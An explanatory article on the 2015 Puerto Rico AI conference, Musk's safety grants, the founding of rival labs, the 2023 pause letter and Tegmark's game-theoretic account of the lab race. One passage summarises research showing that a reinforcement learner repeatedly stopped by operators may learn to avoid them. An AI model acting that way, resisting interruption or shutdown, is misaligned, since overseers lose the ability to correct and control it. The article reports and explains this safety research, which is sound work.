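# Max Tegmark on the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and the race between labs that followed

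## What was the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and what did it achieve?

The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, officially "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", was a private meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, including AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-founded the nonprofit the year before, and he wanted the people who build AI to agree on research that would keep it safe. They did so in an open letter, which thousands of others later signed. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced a donation for that research at the meeting, and later that year he co-founded OpenAI, a rival to Google's DeepMind.

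Tegmark now sees the AI industry as caught in a "race to the bottom", which normally means a competition in which each company becomes less cautious because it expects its rivals to. In August 2026, TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026) reported that he blames lagging regulation for this race. Some of the people who lead AI companies today attended the 2015 conference in San Juan, so what they agreed to there is relevant.

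### Before the meeting

In 2014 there was much public worry about advanced AI but little research on making it safe. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Stephen Hawking wrote an opinion article on AI with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that people who had spent years trying to interest AI researchers in safety had got little response, and that government agencies funded essentially no safety research.

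The main professional body for AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had already run a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. The panel's co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, later joined the scientific committee for the Puerto Rico conference.

FLI grew out of Tegmark's New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, he had worried that technology was gaining power faster than people were gaining the wisdom to manage it. He and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned the nonprofit during his book tour that January. They recruited the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, offered up to $100,000 a year.

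In his 2017 book, Tegmark calls this a resolution for 2014, which fits the other evidence. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing Rob Wiblin's interview with Tegmark for the 80,000 Hours podcast, date it to 1 January 2015, as does Tegmark himself, but that can't be right. The conference opened the next day, after months of preparation, and Tegmark says in the same interview that the resolution led him to start FLI, which held its launch event at MIT in May 2014. This small slip is a reason to check his later recollections against documents from the time.

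### Four days in San Juan

The official goal was to find research directions that could "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls", according to the Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tegmark says more bluntly that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". People had been bickering about how worried to be, and he hoped they would find it easier to agree on projects that could start right away.

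After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four three-hour sessions, with beach time and small-group discussions in between. One was on the economics of automation. Another, "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", included a talk by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and was about what people now usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves itself, was science or fiction. The last session covered law and ethics, starting with how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers". None of the four sessions was about competition between the companies.

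Those companies sent senior people. DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought a year earlier, sent its three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who also sat on the scientific organising committee. (In this field, a "lab" is a company, or part of one, that builds the most capable AI models.) The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, and the founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up. Professors of computer science, economics and law attended too, as did people who already worked on the risks of AI. At least a dozen of the people in the group photograph belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Tallinn, a co-founder of the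 Cambridge centre, funded the meeting, with support from the centre and FLI.

FLI kept journalists out of the conference. Tegmark traces the decision to an MIT event in the autumn of 2014, where Musk talked about space for an hour and then, answering a student's question at the end, said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Most press reports covered only that remark. Tegmark concluded that the media had an incentive to play up divisions when he was trying to find common ground. So FLI also imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

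This probably made people franker. It also means the public record consists of a programme, some slides, the documents the meeting produced and the recollections of attendees, mostly the organisers. There is no transcript to show whether anyone in San Juan argued for slowing AI down or warned that the labs would end up racing.

### The open letter and the research list

FLI announced the open letter on 11 January 2015 in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), though the letter's web page now carries a date in October. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is a few paragraphs long and contains one request. The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They added that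 researchers could begin on concrete problems at once.

For the problems themselves, they pointed to a longer document, which Russell and a group of FLI volunteers had prepared before the conference and revised with the participants' comments. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is the finished version. A good part of it covers questions outside computer science, such as which jobs machines will take first and how that will affect wages, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether anyone can define "autonomy" precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons.

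The technical part has four headings: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security (keeping intruders from manipulating the system), and control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

The difference between verification and validity is the most useful idea in the document. Verifying a system means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a flawless proof can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have specified a clean floor. More proofs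 can't establish that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

Another problem in the long-term half of the list concerns AI systems that can rewrite themselves, perhaps many times over. Ideally, each version would prove that the next one is safe before switching it on. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, prove that another system like itself is reliable without becoming inconsistent.

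The case for such research in 2015 was deliberately modest. Russell and colleagues wrote that estimates of the chance of human-level AI varied widely, but few researchers would confidently call it negligible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to justify a small research budget, just as it justifies home insurance. This argument is sound, but it gives no guidance on what to do if the chance turns out to be large and the date close.

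The letter sets no limit on how capable AI may become and does not call for slower development. No company made even a voluntary commitment in it, meaning a safety promise that a lab can withdraw and the law does not enforce. The research list includes policy as a subject to study, and one of its suggested tests of a good policy is its "ability to avoid stifling desirable technology development".

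The letter says that once AI starts to make money, "a virtuous cycle takes hold" in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums, prompting more investment in research. The signatories, who included DeepMind's founders and Bostrom, endorsed this as good news in 2015. The passage reads oddly now because it is also a fair description of what drove the later race.

AI researchers were willing to support some prohibitions. That July, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis, signed another FLI open letter, this one calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The January letter proposed no such limits on AI in general, surely in part because Tegmark wanted consensus and fewer people would have signed a call for limits. Expectations about when human-level AI would arrive may also have played a part. A month after attending the conference, Ó hÉigeartaigh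 (2015) wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that it was "decades away at least, according to most experts and surveys", and possibly centuries. He was summarising general opinion, not reporting a vote in San Juan, but to someone who believed this, doing the research first would have seemed sensible.

### What came of it

The participants agreed that AI safety deserved more research and that there were specific problems to start on. In FLI's own review of the year, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, published on 31 December, Conn (2015) wrote that the conference had "successfully achieved" its goal. According to Conn, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter", though Tegmark says "almost everyone".

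This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A lab could sign a letter in favour of other people's research without thinking about safety or giving anything up. Some attendees had also already made safety their career.

The signatures from outside the conference are more impressive. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known machine learning researchers, signed, as did Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the four is in the conference photograph. More than 8,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Tegmark argues that this made it hard to dismiss people who worried about AI as ignorant of the subject, because the criticism would now apply to many of the field's leaders. That seems right, and it is probably the meeting's main achievement. He also reports dozens of safety workshops over the following two years, many of them at mainstream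 AI conferences. By 2017 Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, could joke that AI safety was an established field because its meetings had become boring.

It is harder to say how much of this FLI caused. To explain why the concern had surfaced then, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to rapid progress in deep learning, which would have made safety a livelier topic even without the conference. There is at least one sign that the conference itself mattered to outsiders. The charity evaluator GiveWell had been looking into AI risk. According to its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, it paused most of that work when it heard about the meeting, sent people to it, and then took up the letter and the research list.

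Before the conference, Musk had raised a more basic doubt in a phone call with Tegmark on 27 December 2014. He worried that a safety research programme might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers forge ahead while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark won him over by stressing the benefits of making the topic mainstream. Nothing in the letter or the research list would stop a lab from doing what Musk described.

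Tegmark gave his fullest judgements of the meeting before March 2023, when FLI published a letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In January 2017, flying home from a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, he felt more optimistic than he had in a long time. When Wiblin interviewed him in 2022, he still described the purpose of the 2015 conference as making AI safety mainstream, and he thought he and his colleagues had been "definitely right" to take the subject seriously. But he called the way AI had developed since then "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that powerful AI would be harder to build, leaving more time for safety work, and that its builders would understand it better. He also found it hard to imagine humanity deciding to pause and work out how to make it safe.

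Since the pause letter, he has talked much more about regulation. According to MIT News, he told Emily Bobrow of the Wall Street Journal that he wanted something like a Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would make companies prove their products are safe before releasing them. TIME's 2026 profile of him covers the pause letter and FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence but does not mention the Puerto Rico conference.

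## What did Musk's money pay for, and how did rival labs emerge?

Elon Musk's $10 million was for AI safety research, and FLI gave out most of it in two rounds of grants, in 2015 and 2018. In December 2015 Musk also co-founded OpenAI, on which he spent almost four times as much as he had pledged to FLI.

### From pledge to grants

Musk announced the gift at the end of the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI made it public on 15 January 2015. In the public statement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he was giving because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. That can't be the full explanation, since Tegmark had persuaded him by phone before the conference began.

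The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for proposals the same month. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* limited the money to universities and other nonprofits and excluded work on "making AI more capable". Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March, and those who passed the first round sent a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel made the final choice in late June. The main criterion was "expected positive impact per dollar".

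Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million and that 37 teams won grants.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given different totals for this round. In July 2015 it planned to award "about $7 million". Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but its grant page now gives $6.5 million. The 37 individual grants listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, so the number of projects is right and the usual $7 million is slightly high. That figure may have come from the amount FLI had available to spend, which was close to $7 million.

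Musk funded only part of the round, with his share limited to $6 million in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because relying on Musk's money alone would have meant rejecting a number of promising proposals, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It also sent one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, to sit on the review panel. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI lab Anthropic, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

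Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but had some complaints about the process. FLI had emailed finalists to ask them to cut their budgets as far as they could, because cheaper projects stood a better chance. The median grant was only $125,000, for up to three years' work. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to cut budgets put off some strong applicants from leading institutions, and thought this might partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. In hindsight this was a gap, because deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

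FLI reserved the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. Three years later, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced ten more grants, also funded by Musk's pledge. 181 teams had applied for them.

The two rounds account for about $8 million, and it is unclear what became of the other $2 million. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) mentions a later $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI, which may have included it. Tax filings don't settle the matter, because FLI directed the first grants through a donor-advised fund (an account at a community foundation that makes payments on someone else's advice), and the filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* don't separate contributions by donor.

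FLI stopped depending on Musk long ago. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a very large gift in 2021.

### What the research produced

The biggest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Some of the centre's work was technical. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied the problem of switching off reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. If operators keep stopping such a program halfway through a task, it loses reward each time, so it may learn to avoid them. Their paper showed how to adjust the learning process so that the program ignores the interruptions in its training data. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017)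 credits DeepMind's part in the paper with making such worries more mainstream.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley received $342,727, the largest grant for a single research project. It worked on the problem illustrated by the robot vacuum cleaner, that of a wrongly specified goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described a game between a person and a robot. Both score according to the person's goal, but only the person knows that goal. The robot therefore does best by learning from the person's actions, and the person does best by teaching it. A vacuum cleaner of this kind would have to work out whether its owner wanted dirt collected or a clean floor.

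This only works if the robot can correctly infer what people want, even when they make mistakes. Someone who repeatedly breaks a diet, for example, may still want to lose weight. Owain Evans at Oxford, who had a grant of $227,212, worked on how a machine could infer the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent.

Some of the grants were tiny. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that a $49,310 grant would help keep one part-time researcher working until September 2016. Her project, AI Impacts, was trying to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, partly by comparing the brain with supercomputers and partly by looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies.

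After a year and a half, the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy judged four of the 37 projects especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more good enough that it might have funded them itself. It probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers presenting their existing work as safety research.

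The funder had low confidence in these judgements and a stake in the programme. Still, a third of the projects looked promising, which seems a decent result for a new field and a few million dollars.

None of the 37 project titles mentions competition between AI developers, though Bostrom's centre studied it. By 2018, teams were competing, and in that year's round The Anh Han of Teesside University won $224,747 to study what would make such teams keep a safety agreement.

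### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Before Google bought DeepMind, Musk had invested $5 million in the lab to monitor it, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023), an article from TIME. He then began raising the dangers of AI with Google co-founder Larry Page, an old friend at whose house he often stayed, but Page was dismissive.

Musk and Larry Page had a heated argument at one of Musk's birthday parties in California's wine country. Page described a future in which people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best one winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to the digital life of the future, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

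Accounts differ on when this happened. TIME dates it to 2013, which would be before Google bought DeepMind. A Business Insider report quoted by the SSC Podcast (2024) places it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, which would be between the Puerto Rico conference and the founding of OpenAI. Musk is not the only source for Page's opinion. A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* notes that Tegmark's *Life 3.0* also describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

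DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of selling to Google. The board met only once, in August 2015, when the founders gathered outside advisers at SpaceX with Musk as host.

By then Musk was already discussing a new lab. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had emailed him the idea on 25 May 2015, less than five months after the conference. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is the clearest evidence that at least one founder saw OpenAI as a competitor to Google from the start.

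OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Adam Lashinsky reported in Fortune that they planned to spend up to $1 billion, slowly at first, on research for non-commercial uses, and to share that research widely. He also relayed a colleague's complaint that the group included many prominent technology figures but no policymakers or consumer advocates. Ilya Sutskever, who had been in Puerto Rico, left Google to lead the research.

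One argument for sharing research was that it would stop a single company from controlling AI. Bostrom examined this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which he wrote with support from his FLI grant. Musk was helping to fund both that grant and OpenAI, which favored openness. Bostrom thought openness would mostly do good in the short term. But if everyone published their code and scientific results, the leading developers might be so close when advanced AI arrived that none could slow down for safety without falling behind.

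In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, Tegmark (2016) described a race in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, rather than between labs. He argued that people could learn to handle fire and cars from their mistakes, but might have only one chance with nuclear weapons or strong AI.

He thought wisdom had "gained significant momentum in 2015", because AI safety had become mainstream and received funding. The essay does not mention OpenAI or competition between AI companies.

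It does contain the idea he would have needed, which is that incentives can drive people to a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone even though everyone would be better off if they all changed together. Tegmark used this idea, which he credited to Jaan Tallinn, to explain why people manage technology so badly. His examples included overfishing and global warming. He wanted stronger incentives for the people who develop technology, and he listed laws among the tools that earlier societies had used.

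### Asilomar and the return to Puerto Rico

FLI held its second AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California. About 160 people came, twice as many as in 2015, and they produced 23 principles for developing AI. Unlike the 2015 open letter, the principles dealt directly with competition. Under the principle on "race avoidance", teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards".

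According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), Hassabis and Musk signed the principles, and research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them. In August 2018 the California legislature unanimously endorsed them in a non-binding resolution, which FLI's report incorrectly calls a "new law". The principles had no means of enforcement, and they did not define corner-cutting or set up any way for one lab to check on another.

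FLI got a more definite commitment on weapons, though it was voluntary. In July 2018, more than 240 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

Court exhibits from Musk's lawsuit show how little some of the people involved trusted one another. In September 2017, eight months after Asilomar, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman emailed Musk about who should control OpenAI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could use AGI to set up a dictatorship, and so they did not want a company structure that would let Musk do the same. Musk left OpenAI's board the following February.

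In January 2019, FLI returned to Puerto Rico for the Beneficial AGI conference. The next month, Tegmark called it "a great success" and looked forward to the collaborations it would lead to.

### From OpenAI's for-profit arm to xAI

In March 2019, two months after the second Puerto Rico conference, OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors to raise money for computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Its investment eventually reached $13 billion, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

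Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims.

By 2021 Amodei, who had become OpenAI's head of research, had left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded a competitor, Anthropic. They presented it as a lab focused on safety. Tallinn led its first large funding round.

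OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released its first Claude model, and Musk signed FLI's pause letter. That month he also registered a new AI company, xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

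## How has Tegmark explained the race since 2023?

Since the pause letter of March 2023, Tegmark has mostly explained the race as a trap. He thinks the people who run the labs mean well and know the dangers, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. His proposed solution has changed more than this explanation. In the spring of 2023 he wanted public pressure to make the labs pause together. By that autumn he was asking governments to set safety standards that would slow the labs down whether they agreed or not.

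### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

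During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Developers would also work with policymakers to create new regulators, track large computing clusters and establish liability for harm. Other AI research could continue.

This went far beyond the 2015 open letter, which had asked only for research. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the signatories responded, "That point is now."

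By FLI's count, 31,810 people have signed the letter. Press figures differ, partly because signatures kept arriving. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and TIME printed 3,000 that September before correcting the number to more than 30,000. Totals above 50,000 also circulate, perhaps because they include signatures FLI had not checked. Some of the earliest names were false because someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters added people who had never signed.

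Tegmark told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the pause was limited to six months to remove the objection about China. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the same argument in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, saying that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. But FLI also admitted that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause was too short to complete them.

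The FAQ also contains an early version of Tegmark's explanation of the race. FLI believed that the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep going, and that this pressure would ease if all of them publicly committed to pausing.

### Why no lab stops alone

Tegmark developed this idea in his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published in April 2023. He blamed the race on Moloch, his name for a system of incentives that sets people against one another until all are worse off. Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. The modern usage comes from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay that the podcast lists among the works mentioned in the episode.

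Since 2023, Tegmark has applied the bad Nash equilibrium from his 2016 essay to the AI companies. Nobody in such an equilibrium has to be wicked. Fishermen empty the sea because each expects the others to take whatever he leaves. A social media company that made its algorithm less manipulative would lose revenue to its competitors.

He described the leaders of those companies as idealists who see great promise in AI and are moving faster than they would like. Shareholders could replace an executive who slowed down alone. Pressure on the whole industry would give every executive an excuse to slow down at the same time. Tegmark thought this was realistic because people had beaten Moloch before, for example with arms control treaties. Biologists had also held back from risky genetic experiments in the 1970s.

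He also explained why he now wanted to slow AI down. For years he had hoped to win his "wisdom race" by speeding up the wisdom. But since 2014, AI had advanced faster than he expected, while technical safety research and policy had both moved more slowly, so the remaining option was to buy time.

Later that month, in the TIME article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people refuse to look at. He listed four things that developers of powerful AI should avoid to prevent runaway self-improvement: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving outside programmers access to it, and starting an arms race. The industry had done all four, which he took as proof that it could not regulate itself.

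Even so, he wrote that he truly believed the people in charge had "the best intentions", and he praised those who had spoken publicly about the risks. He thought commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis to do anything but carry on, and he concluded that "no player can pause alone". Neither man had agreed to the pause.

### A worked example

A small game shows what that sentence requires. The numbers are an illustration and not Tegmark's. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race, and without a disaster they get the following:

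| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If at least one lab races, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster, in which case both labs get −10 instead.

Suppose Lab B races. Lab A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, if it races too, and −10*p* if it pauses. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, which is more than zero for every *p* below 1, because pausing does not reduce Lab A's risk of disaster.

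If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 for certain by pausing too, or an expected 4 − 14*p* by racing. Racing is better for Lab A only when *p* is below 1/14, or about 7%.

A lab that fears disaster will therefore still refuse to pause alone, but if *p* is above 7%, it would keep an agreement that it trusted. In his TIME article, Tegmark cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. With *p* at 10%, a lab could expect 2.6 from breaking the agreement and 3 from keeping it.

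Labs find it hard to pause because each has to trust its rival to pause too. If a lab sees a 10% risk of disaster, pausing makes sense only if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to pause. At a 20% risk, that threshold falls to 31%, so labs need less trust in each other when they see a greater risk.

When *p* is below 7%, trust is not enough and the agreement needs a penalty for cheating. At 2%, a lab that cheats can expect a payoff of 3.72 instead of 3, so the penalty has to be greater than 0.72. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to be twice as large. The pause letter's call for a verifiable pause mattered for this reason, though the letter set out no penalties.

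The game assumes that a second racer does not make disaster more likely. This is doubtful, because two labs in a race to the bottom should be more dangerous than one. If one racer creates a 10% chance of disaster and a second raises it above 18%, a lab does better by pausing even while its rival races. Tegmark's claim that nobody can pause alone therefore holds only if each lab thinks that joining the race adds fairly little to the danger. A lab can easily believe this, particularly if it considers itself more careful than its rivals.

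### From a pause to government standards

No pause followed. In September 2023, TIME asked Tegmark how the situation differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier. "Power has grown even faster than I expected," he replied, while regulation had progressed even more slowly. He also asked how it could be ethical for a few unelected technology leaders to take such risks on everyone's behalf. This was harsher than anything he had put to them in April, but it doesn't contradict his earlier view that they were trapped, because trapped people can still be responsible for the risks they take.

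That month Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark for the news site Semafor in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said many were anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites. He considered the letter a great success by that standard and pointed to the Senate hearings that followed.

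On balance Tegmark's account is believable, though it could be a convenient one to give after a failure. In its March FAQ, FLI had called it "the central hope" that the racing companies would pause and coordinate. But people can hope for what they don't expect, and in 2022 Tegmark had already told Rob Wiblin that he found it hard to imagine humanity deciding to pause.

He also explained the race to Albergotti by comparing it to everybody driving at full speed towards a cliff because there was a lot of money at its edge. Many of the drivers thought that when they got there, AI would give them enough power to turn round and stop everyone behind them. Thick fog covered the cliff, so nobody knew where the edge was.

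A lab that expects to end the race by winning it has much more to gain from breaking an agreement than one that races for fear of its shareholders. In the game above, if the prize for racing alone were 40 instead of 4, a lab would do better to cheat unless the chance of disaster were over 74%. Public pressure would hardly be enough to keep such a lab to an agreement.

Tegmark's answer was an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, first in individual countries and then internationally. A company would have to wait until it could show that its system was safe. A pause would then be a side effect of the safety standards, and nobody would have to volunteer for it.

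Albergotti objected that an AI system has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then it may be too late. Tegmark replied that governments regulate dangerous biological research while it is under way, not only its products. Albergotti said there had been a lab leak anyway. (He seems to have meant the origin of Covid-19, which is still in dispute.) Tegmark said this only showed the need for stronger rules, since the United States had none for AI.

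That answer is weaker than the first. If biosafety rules sometimes fail, AI rules may fail too, and Tegmark's case is that a single failure with superintelligence could be final. He accepted a similar limit on his proposal to make companies liable for the harm their systems cause. He said liability would come too late if humans went extinct, but smaller disasters would happen first, and liability for those would teach companies to be careful.

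In November 2024 Tegmark told Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that the United States and China were in a suicide race rather than an arms race, in which "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). In April 2023 he had written that the race to superintelligence was "probably" a suicide race. By 2024 he had dropped the "probably" and was applying the phrase to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he also contrasted this race there, on 12 November, with using AI responsibly to solve real problems.

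Calling the race a suicide race is a stronger claim than calling it a trap, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. In the game, the advantage of racing against a rival who also races is 1 − *p*, which falls to zero as disaster becomes certain. A lab that fully agreed with Tegmark would have no reason to race. The labs must therefore think the danger is much smaller than he does, or believe that they in particular could keep control. So the race comes from disagreement about the risk as well as from competition.

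Some of the people Tegmark debates think the risk is small. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who was on stage with him in Lisbon, dismissed both apocalyptic and utopian visions of AI, and expected it to spread through society much as the internet had.

Tegmark has kept to his explanation since then. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode about the Puerto Rico conference, he said that the ideals of those years had "gradually fallen to competitive pressures". On 31 October 2026, L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026) relayed his interview with the newspaper Corriere della Sera. He said that AI was already out of control, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman were trapped, and that the world had to intervene. He also said that the technology giants could not break "the curse", which sounds a lot like Moloch. Zazoom's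 *L'Ai è già fuori controllo L'allarme di Tegmark fisico del MIT* (2026) carried the same message that day.

Musk is the best example of the trap and also the hardest to judge. He signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered xAI. He could have wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone, or he could have wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up.

### Hassabis's objections and the question of China

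Demis Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all refused to sign the pause letter. Hassabis later explained why to Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about Hassabis and DeepMind. "A six-month moratorium doesn't help", he said. He argued that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless, because the whole world would have to pause, including China. He also asked who would have monitored it.

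He thought that a pause could even make things worse. During a ten-year moratorium, chips and data centres would keep improving. When it ended, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has now, and the race would be "insane". He said the race was already insane, but at least there were only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

Mallaby agrees that a pause by itself would not have achieved much. The objection also drew support from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He refused to sign because he wanted governments to ban the most advanced AI development outright.

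These objections complicate Tegmark's account of well-meaning executives who would like to stop. FLI believed in 2023 that the labs wanted a pause, but Hassabis, at least, was strongly against this one. But his objection was largely that nobody could make everyone comply, which is close to Tegmark's own diagnosis. Two months later Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

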